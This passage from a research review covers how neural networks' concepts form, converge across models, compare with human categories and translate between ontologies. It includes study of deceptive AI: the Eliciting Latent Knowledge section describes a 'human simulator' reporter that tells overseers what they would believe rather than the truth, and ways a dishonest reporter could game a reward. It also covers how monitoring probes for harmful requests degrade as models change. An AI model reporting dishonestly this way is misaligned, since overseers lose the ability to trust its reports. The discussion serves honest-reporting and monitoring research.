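| Broad, then narrow | Enrichment | Differentiation |
| Narrow, then broad | Enrichment | Coalescence |

In the artificial language, the network probably keeps the broad category after it learns the local groups. Every Q word still comes after a P word, so treating the Q words alike still helps it predict. That would make the change enrichment, even though the network's early mistakes came from a concept that was too broad for the task.

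Coalescence, in which two concepts merge into one, is more plausible in the multilingual models. It would have occurred if a feature for an English word and one for its French equivalent both stopped firing as a shared feature began firing in their place. But a feature can lose its influence on verb agreement and still fire on the same words, so researchers would need to check its firing and its influence separately, and on more than one task.

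The order in which a model learns concepts could test the gradual view more sharply. That view can explain a broad start when broad patterns are stronger and a narrow start when narrow ones are, so the order tests it only if researchers measure the strengths before they look at the order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have calculated the modes for samples of real text with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. If a model trained on such a sample consistently learned a weaker pattern before a stronger one, something besides their strength would have to explain the order.

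## Whether larger models come closer to human concepts

Comparing small and large models raises two questions. The first is whether larger models add new concepts or arrange the same ones differently. The second is whether models' concepts become more alike as the models grow, and whether they also become more like human concepts. Larger models could group things in similar ways that still differ from how people group them.

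### Does scale add concepts or rearrange them?

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the finished 12-billion-parameter model. Another model named the features, and the researchers kept only those whose activity could be predicted well from their names. They then counted how many of these concepts were active in each model.

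Fewer than 5% of these concepts were active in models below 200 million parameters. Between the 160-million and 410-million models, the share jumped by 92.9 percentage points, to about 95%. As the largest model trained, the share stayed below 3% for the first 1,000 steps, fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 points in the next 10,000, and ended above 99%. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for these concepts, and that the drop might be a reorganization or a temporary problem with training.

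The dictionary came from the final checkpoint of the largest model, so it would miss any concept found only in smaller models or earlier in training. Scale could therefore appear only to add concepts, even if it also replaced some.

The dictionary may also not have worked on the smaller models. Their activations have fewer dimensions, so Sawmya and colleagues rotated them to match the largest model's as closely as possible. The match was poor for the smallest model, where similarities between pairs of questions correlated at only 0.34 with those in the largest model. The match improved sharply starting at 410 million parameters, the size at which the concepts seemed to appear, so the jump in concepts may partly reflect the dictionary beginning to work.

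The study also cannot show how the concepts are arranged, because its autoencoder let only one feature fire per question. A "physics" feature and a "science" feature could never fire together, so the coverage test could not show that one contained the other. A crosscoder trained on models of several sizes at once, with more features active per question, would better test whether scale rearranges a hierarchy.

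### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks increasingly represent data in the same way. As vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between items more alike. Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

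*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes what this statistical model would contain. The similarity between the representations of two events, *a* and *b*, would match how much more often they occur together than chance predicts:

log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))]

If two events each occur in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 5.

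To test for convergence, researchers give a vision model some images and a language model the captions, then compare how the two models arrange the same items. The result depends on what they compare. Suppose two models place four items at these points along a line:

| | Salmon | Wolf | Dog | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Model B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Four measures give these scores, where 1 is perfect agreement:

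| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | Each item's nearest neighbours (here, only the nearest one) | 1 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | The shortest set of links that connects all the items | 1 |
| Distance-aware tree overlap | The same links, with less credit when their lengths differ | 0.60 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | All the similarities between items at once | 0.76 |

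In both models the salmon's nearest neighbour is the wolf, the oak's is the dog, and the wolf and dog are nearest to each other. The shortest set of links is also the same: salmon–wolf, wolf–dog and dog–oak. But the salmon–wolf link has length 2 in one model and 5 in the other, and the dog–oak link has the reverse. The distance-aware measure gives each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / τ)

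where *d*_A and *d*_B are its lengths and a smaller τ is stricter. With τ = 1, the two mismatched links each count for 0.4 and the wolf–dog link counts in full, for an average of 0.60. With τ = 0.1, the average falls to 0.33. For items on a line, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two sets of positions.

### How much of the convergence is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. The similarity measure CKA gives even unrelated activations a score above zero, and this chance score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance this way, because two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs of layers to compare, while two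 10-layer models have 100.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times gave them a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. They then computed

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

and counted anything below the threshold as zero.

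Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

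Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. When the pairing of *m* items is random, the average CKA score is

√(*R*_A*R*_B) / (*m* − 1)

where *R* is roughly the number of dimensions that a layer actually uses. With 1,024 items, two layers that each use 100 dimensions would score about 0.10 by chance, and two that use 300 would score 0.29. The chance score for neighbour overlap is the same for every pair of layers, about 0.01 with ten neighbours.

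The threshold for the best pair of layers follows the highest of these chance scores, even if the best match occurs between other layers. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.33, so the larger pair now looks less similar. Shi and colleagues found changes like this in real models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the language model's size within a family:

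| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, but their own evidence for it is limited. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, and the trend also depended on how they prepared the activations. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, normalizing the activations differently changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the neighbour result, which held after Gröger and colleagues' calibration, can reverse under another reasonable normalization.

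You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, raised another objection to the comparison. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so the two measures differ in two ways at once. They introduced spanning-tree overlap, a global measure that ignores distances. After calibration, it generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement dropped to 83% of its original level at τ = 1, 35% at τ = 0.1 and 5.5% at τ = 0.01, and the trend with size flattened. Local agreement fell almost as fast. They conclude that models come to share the local and global structure of relations between items, but much less of the geometry.

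The finding about distances is more convincing than the one about global structure. A spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the four-item example it has no other links. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. They could not show that larger models agree more on the remaining links.

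Agreement between models can also rise and still be low. With 256 images, Shi and colleagues found that a typical vision–language pair shared about 9% of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 4% by chance. With 16,384 images, it shared less than 1%. The drop is partly because adding images makes the test harder, since the ten nearest neighbours are then much closer together. Overlap is fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the number of images.

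### What agreement would prove about hierarchy

Two models can agree on neighbours without sharing a hierarchy. One way to build a hierarchy from distances is to join the closest items first, then the closest groups. In the four-item example, this method joins the wolf and the dog first in both models. In Model A, it adds the salmon next and the oak last, so one group contains all the animals and nothing else. In Model B, it adds the oak before the salmon, so there is no such group. The two models still agree perfectly on neighbours and on the spanning tree, and their CKA score is fairly high.

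Shi and colleagues show that agreement on how all the distances rank from shortest to longest would determine this kind of tree. Nobody has shown that models reach that agreement as they grow. Even if they did, a tree of items would show only which groups are possible. It could not show which concept contains the other, because the distance from "dog" to "animal" is the same in both directions. A model also might never use the groups in its predictions.

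It is also unclear what the shared structure represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to models a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses seen in poor light. It might represent "dog" and respond to the horses in error, or it might correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light". Finding the same pattern in a second model would not show which is right. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state, so researchers need to study how models use their representations as well as how similar they are.

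Other critics accept that models share structure but doubt that reality explains it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge on them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Overlapping training data could also produce the shared structure. Convergence would still be useful to know about, since a grouping that appears in many networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

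### Comparing models with people

Psychologists have measured human categories since the 1970s, when Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical various things were of categories such as "bird" or "furniture". Robins are typical birds, for instance, while bats only resemble birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared data from three classic studies of human categories, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the activations of more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

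They first grouped the items by their activations, using as many groups as people had, and scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Scores at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. Size mattered less than the type of model. BERT-large, an older 340-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models 100 times larger.

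The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues tested whether models represent a typical bird, such as a robin, as closer to "bird" than an unusual one. The correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was even weaker in the layers that best matched human categories. This suggests that the models separate birds from furniture without organizing birds around typical examples as people do. But the similarity between two words is an indirect measure of typicality, and a model might express its knowledge of typicality in other ways.

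Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score is the sum of two terms. The first is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is, so dividing eight items into two groups of four adds one bit. The second measures how spread out the items in each group are. The models' groups scored better than human categories, but the grouping method favors groups with little spread in the model's activations, and less spread improves the score. Much of the models' advantage may therefore come from the choice of grouping method and score.

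In OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories rose from near zero at step 1,000 to about 0.45 at step 100,000. It then improved slowly while the best-matching layer moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Shani and colleagues call this second phase reorganization. By the definitions used here, it is mainly a change of location, like the migration of features in vision transformers, because agreement did not fall.

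Researchers can also question models directly, which lets them include models whose activations are not public. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Across 64 general statements about categories, the models' answers correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. The best of these correlations are much stronger than those Shani and colleagues found in activations, though the tasks differ.

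Agreement was weaker for everyday events. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether people and models agree on which events are typical, using 28 combinations of model and prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

Models can also resemble one another more than they resemble people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category, such as a fruit, and compared their answers with those people give first. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers, against 34% of people's. The models and the people had the same most popular answer in only five categories. Orange was the first answer of 14% of people but made up only 3 of 828 model answers. Still, 92% of the models' answers were ones that some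 person also gave, so the models had learned the same category members as people but named a much narrower range of them.

Whether larger models are more human-like depends on the human behaviour being compared. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that larger Pythia models better match the words people choose to continue a sentence, though the match is not necessarily good. Earlier studies, however, usually found that smaller models better predict how long people take to read each word.

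### Concepts that people lack

Some researchers expect capable models to move away from human concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and the way people do it may depend on their needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful for difficult tasks. The world may also be very different from how people conceive it, so a better model of it would contain stranger concepts.

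The essay argues that alien concepts are unlikely for visible things, such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features they use. It predicts alien concepts in mathematics and physics, where people have often replaced their own concepts, and in specialized activities that call for new ones, as chess did. If so, a model's concept hierarchy could keep familiar categories for animals while its categories in theoretical subjects become hard for people to recognize.

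*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model uses but that has no adequate human counterpart. The paper begins with a counting argument. A network with *N* possible internal states has 2^*N* possible groups of those states, so even ten states allow 1,024 groups. People could never describe more than a small fraction of the groups in a real network. But the paper accepts that most of these groups have no meaning for the model. The same argument applies to the states of a human brain, so it shows that alien concepts are possible but not that models have any.

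Their argument about research methods is stronger. Probes can find only what researchers have already named, and researchers usually judge features by whether someone can describe them. Sawmya and colleagues, for example, discarded every feature without a reliable name. They would probably have discarded a concept that people lack, so the fact that published features look familiar is weak evidence that models think as we do.

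Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the opposite expectation, that people can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases, even though networks often use concepts that are not obvious to us. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture that must hold for interpretability research to succeed, which is not in itself a reason to think it true. Training favours some overlap with human concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues also accept, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

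Pierucci and colleagues explain how to look for a xeno-representation, though they do not identify a confirmed one. Researchers should be able to find the same structure repeatedly, changing it should affect the model in a consistent way, and attempts to describe it should keep failing or producing different answers. These tests are useful, but ordinary features that are merely hard to label may also pass them, such as the text-encoding features that Stecher and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

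The best candidates for alien concepts so far come from AlphaZero, whose games contain patterns absent from human play. This fits the prediction that such concepts will appear in specialized activities. But AlphaZero never learned from people, so it is a poor guide to how often alien concepts appear in language models. People may also be able to learn these patterns, even though no one has played them.

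## When one ontology can be translated into another

A model's later concepts may be able to express its earlier ones, just as people may be able to define an unfamiliar concept in their own terms. Kuhn and Davidson debated such translation mainly through examples. Some AI researchers have tried to describe it mathematically, usually because they want a system's goals, or its answers to questions, to keep their meaning when its ontology changes.

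### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its ontology. One example is an agent schooled in classical physics that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no atoms in the old sense, so its goal no longer tells it what to prefer.

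A designer could avoid this crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may manipulate whatever produces them.

de Blanc's own method applies to small models with a fixed list of states. The agent cannot see which state it is in. Each action *x* moves it between states with certain probabilities, which form a table *T*ˣ, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities, which form a table *A*. The old ontology has tables *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀, and the new one has *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁.

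The method needs two maps. One, φ, turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The other, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, and despite its name it need not exactly reverse φ. A program chooses both maps so that each ontology can stand in for the other as closely as possible. For the old ontology to stand in for the new one, it needs

*T*₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ and *A*₁ ≈ *A*₀φ

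The first formula, read from right to left, translates a new state into old terms, predicts an action's effect in those terms, and translates the result back. The program starts from random maps and keeps small changes that reduce the mismatch. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The last column below shows what the same map would do to a different goal, standing in the old cell 2.

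| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal. With the other goal, the agent would treat the middle cell as half as good as cell 2, although nothing in the goal implies this. The translation also predicts poorly there. If the agent moves right from the middle cell, it always reaches cell 4, but the translated prediction gives this only a 36% chance and gives the right end 50%. The program also found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

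The method cannot distinguish between states that behave alike. Suppose a sealed box holds either a diamond or a piece of glass, and no action or observation depends on which. The method ignores the names of states and compares only their behavior, so mapping the old diamond state to the new diamond state fits no better than mapping it to the new glass state. An agent that wanted the diamond could end up wanting the glass. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

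### Natural latents

de Blanc's method looks for the best available translation between two known ontologies. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are guaranteed to have a translation, whatever the other ontology turns out to be.

They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains these predictions with a latent, a variable that neither of them observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. She can be sure if her latent Λ meets two conditions:

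- **Mediation.** Λ explains all the dependence between the parts. Once its value is known, *X*₁ reveals nothing more about *X*₂: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to recover Λ, so there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. They assume that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, but not necessarily redundancy.

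To see why the guarantee holds, suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. Then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both give the value of Alice's latent, so they are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

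*H*(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average uncertainty, in bits, about Alice's latent given Bob's. ε_med measures how much dependence Bob's latent leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing only one part. If both errors are small, the translation is nearly exact.

Alice cannot get the guarantee with weaker conditions. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from *X*₁. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so her latent must also be recoverable from *X*₂. The redundancy condition is that both hold. A concept that fails it may still translate into some particular ontology, but not into every ontology Bob might use.

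### Two thousand flips of a coin

A coin has a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and is flipped 2,000 times. *X*₁ is the first 1,000 flips and *X*₂ is the rest. The two halves are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately. An estimate of a bias *p* from 1,000 flips has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000), which is at most 0.016. If one half of the data has 620 heads in 1,000 flips and the other has 608, the estimates are 0.620 and 0.608, and neither gives the exact bias.

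Wentworth and Lorell therefore calculate the error for a coarser quantity, whether most of the flips in the first half were heads. The second half usually gives the same answer, except when the bias is close to 0.5, and knowing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this quantity. By the theorem, any latent that explains the dependence between the halves determines the quantity to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee is weaker for a finer description, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth. Rounding creates ten borders where the halves can disagree, and a similar calculation gives roughly 0.5 bits of uncertainty, out of about 3.4 bits in total.

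Bob might describe the coin by its shape and centre of mass without mentioning a bias. If his model predicts the flips equally well and explains why the halves resemble each other, someone could still calculate the bias from his model, to about the precision that 1,000 flips allow.

The outcome of the 17th flip has no such guarantee, because it is recorded in the first half of the flips and the second half gives only the odds. If the coin lands heads 62% of the time, knowing that bias still leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the 17th flip, almost as much as the 1 bit for a fair coin.

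Whether the bias meets the redundancy condition also depends on how the world is divided into parts. If each of the 2,000 flips counted as a separate part, the bias would fail the condition, because a single flip reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts. Alice and Bob also have to agree on the parts, an assumption that may not hold when their ontologies differ.

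### Old and new scientific theories

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to science by treating an old theory as Alice's model and its successor as Bob's. Suppose the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new one explains all the dependence between them. Any concept in the old theory that is a natural latent over those parts then carries over to the new one. Scientists could check today whether a concept meets the two conditions for a natural latent, without knowing the new theory.

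The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Any moderately large region of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of well-separated regions are nearly independent. The quantum ontology of de Blanc's agent may not include classical atoms, but if it explains what different regions of a gas have in common, it must determine the temperature. The agent's goal therefore has a translation, although the theorem does not provide a way to find it.

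A translation in this sense is only a rule for calculating one variable from another. Priestley believed that how brightly a candle burned in either of two gas samples from the same jar showed how much phlogiston the air contained. Modern chemists can calculate the same quantity from the lack of oxygen, but the calculation leaves out Priestley's belief that burning things give off a substance. Natural latents therefore show that a concept's values can survive a change of theory, but not whether the inferences people drew from it survive too.

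### A predictor that uses none of our concepts

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to get honest answers from an AI system even in the worst case. They imagine a system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans that look good. Some plans look good only because a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must in some sense register this to forecast the footage correctly, so people want to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

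They could train a second component, the reporter, to answer such questions from the predictor's internal activity, using cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human concepts. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which is when an honest answer matters.

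People might try to label the difficult cases correctly by learning to use the predictor's own model of the world. This approach fails if there is an ontology mismatch, where the best predictive model has no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People using this model would predict the footage very well but would not know how to use it to say where the diamond is.

In one kind of mismatch, the predictor might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects. In another, it might forecast society from principles that don't involve individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a person would not recognize the predictor's internal workings as concepts.

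A mismatch can also make the dishonest reporter easier to learn. The direct translator has to connect every level of description between, say, physical fields and people in a room, so it may grow more complex as the predictor does. The human simulator only has to copy human reasoning, which doesn't become more complex. Training that favours simple solutions could therefore favour the simulator. *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

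Having a translation would not guarantee honest reports either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people and the AI system use the same variables, so there is no mismatch between them. It proves that if feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, training may still produce a reporter that copies the evaluator. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it would make mistakes in some other situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable reporter will copy them.

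Natural latents offer only limited help with the diamond. Suppose a tampered camera shows a diamond throughout, and we split the footage in half. Either half is enough to tell that the picture shows a diamond, so the guarantee covers that concept, but neither is enough to tell whether the diamond is there. To cover the diamond itself, we would need two parts of the world that are each enough to determine where it is. People and the predictor would also have to make the same predictions about those parts, but their predictions differ whenever the plan has fooled people.

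Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful than their counterexamples suggest. They think the true correspondence between an alien model and everyday objects might "click into place" and be obviously right once people found it, though they want to explain how people would recognize it. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that if the predictor has and uses information about the diamond, as the problem assumes, its ontology must overlap with ours somewhere, and that without any overlap the problem has no solution.

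### The quantum-field predictor

The most discussed example of a mismatch comes from *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024). Wentworth thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, expects AI systems to have concepts fundamentally unlike ours. Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being right. If it is, Wentworth argues, an AI system could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words in them mean.

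In the comments, Wentworth describes an AI system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict people extremely well by simulating them within its model. But it would not reason with concepts such as "person" or "promise", so anyone instructing it would have to define these in terms of fields. Wentworth does not expect a real system to work this way, but uses the example to show that a system can be capable without using human concepts.

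One commenter replied that such a system could switch to our concepts when we asked it a question, as physicists still solve ordinary mechanics problems without using relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, answered that it wouldn't need to, because it could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the page would earn points from the grader, as the human simulator does.

The commenter then asked why the difference matters if the system behaves as though it understood us. It matters when nobody reviews the system's plans. A system told to improve a company in ways that people would accept must then decide what counts as "accepting", and two systems that agreed on every reviewed case could act very differently.

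Another objection is that a complete mismatch would also weaken the system. If it could not understand our concepts at all, it could not learn from our books or easily manipulate us, and it would have to rediscover much of science by experiment. This is a good objection to the idea of a completely untranslatable ontology, but it does not apply to the quantum-field predictor, which could predict the text of books and the behavior of people without using human concepts.

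Yudkowsky's own comment is more moderate than the view Wentworth describes. He would not be surprised if an AI system had a distinct concept of an electron, but he expects larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, a system with no sense of effort might have no equivalent of "easy to understand". Wentworth replied a year and a half later that a system might well have this concept for predicting people, but would not use it in its own thinking as people do.

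The theorem on natural latents still applies to the quantum-field predictor. If the state of its fields explains what two regions of a gas have in common, that state determines the temperature. But the rule for calculating the temperature might be extremely long, and the predictor might never carry out the calculation. Whether a translation exists is therefore less of a problem in this example than how much computation it takes and whether the predictor uses it.

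### A formal account of splitting and merging

These arguments compare an ontology with its replacement but do not describe how one turns into the other. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, treats that change as a search for shorter descriptions. Each concept is a string of bits that describes part of an agent's experience, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. If two concepts *P*₁ and *P*₂ together describe the experience *I*, the cost of keeping them separate is

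excess = *K*(*P*₁) + *K*(*P*₂) − *K*(*I*)

Hu requires that any two of these three strings be enough to recover the third. A good division of experience keeps the excess small. The excess is close to zero when the concepts neither repeat each other nor add anything that was not in the experience.

An agent assigns new information to the concept whose description it lengthens least. Hu mentions Pluto as an example of a concept's boundary moving. In an invented illustration, describing the planets takes 1,000 bits and describing small icy bodies takes 800. Adding Pluto would lengthen the first description to 1,090 bits or the second to 840. The total is 1,890 bits with Pluto among the planets and 1,840 with Pluto among the icy bodies, so the agent moves Pluto to the icy bodies. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so in practice an agent would have to compare the best descriptions it had found.

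Hu also proves that some regroupings are impossible. Suppose four numbers are related by *B* = *A* + *Z* and *D* = *C* + *Z*, so that *Z* links *A* with *B* and *C* with *D*. We can regroup them by defining *X* = *A* − *C*, which also equals *B* − *D* and so links *A* with *C* and *B* with *D*. But if the first relation is instead *B* = *A* × *Z*, in arithmetic modulo a large prime, there are numbers for which no such *X* exists. A learner could therefore have a good set of concepts that it cannot rearrange around a new shared concept without adding information. The original description remains complete and usable, so this is not incommensurability.

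### Differentiation, coalescence and reclassification

Suppose differentiation splits an old concept "dog", which included wolves, into separate concepts for dogs and wolves. If either of two glimpses of an animal was enough to settle whether it was a "dog" in the old sense, the new ontology must be able to express the old concept, as "dog or wolf". The theorem does not guarantee that the old ontology can express the new concepts, because the old ontology cannot explain why an animal that howls in one glimpse also looks like a wolf in the next, and so fails the mediation condition. A child's fused idea of weight and density is a harder case. If she judges the same piece of metal by its weight on one occasion and by its heaviness for its size on another, the two occasions do not give a single value, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation. In the dog example, de Blanc's method would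 map both new states to the old "dog" and assign dogs and wolves equal value, even if the designer had only pets in mind.

In coalescence, "caterpillar" and "butterfly" become one concept, a creature with two stages of life. Two glimpses of an insect a minute apart would both show a caterpillar or both show a butterfly. Any new ontology that explains this agreement has to keep the distinction somewhere, perhaps as the insect's stage of life. If the new ontology had only one state for both, de Blanc's map would have to divide that state between the two old ones, as it does with the corridor's middle cell, and give it a value somewhere between theirs. Hu's account explains why concepts might merge. In Hu's example, the morning star and the evening star need only one description once astronomers recognize both as Venus.

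Natural latents cover reclassification least well, because the theorem deals with concepts one at a time. "Whale" can satisfy both conditions before and after it moves from fish to mammal, and the theorem does not determine which concepts contain it. The theorem may still guarantee that the new ontology can express the old concept "fish", as something like "fish-shaped swimmer", if people could recognize its members from any glimpse of their shape. de Blanc's models contain no hierarchy, so the move would matter only if it changed what the agent predicts. Hu's account covers reclassification most directly, since facts about whales would move to "mammal" as soon as that made the whole description shorter, but by Hu's theorem on regrouping, a suitable rearrangement does not always exist.

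## Keeping human labels accurate while a model changes

A company that monitors a language model might use a probe for harmful requests, a list of named features or a tool that describes activations in words. Researchers fit each of these to one version of the model. When the company trains the model further or replaces it, a label can become inaccurate because the signal it relies on has moved or because the concept itself has changed.

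### When a direction turns

A linear probe measures how far an activation extends along one direction. If training turns the feature's direction by an angle θ and the probe stays the same, the probe picks up a fraction cos θ of the signal. That fraction is 87% at 30 degrees and 17% at 80 degrees.

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, then

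AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Here is what would happen to a probe that starts with *d* = 2:

| Turn | Signal left | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.92 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.89 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.76 |
| 80° | 17% | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

A moderate turn therefore does little harm, while one like the near-right-angle turn in Pythia around step 1,000 would make the probe useless.

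Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on models derived from it. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos then applied the same probes to two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

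Judging by the angles, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes in the reasoning models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes.

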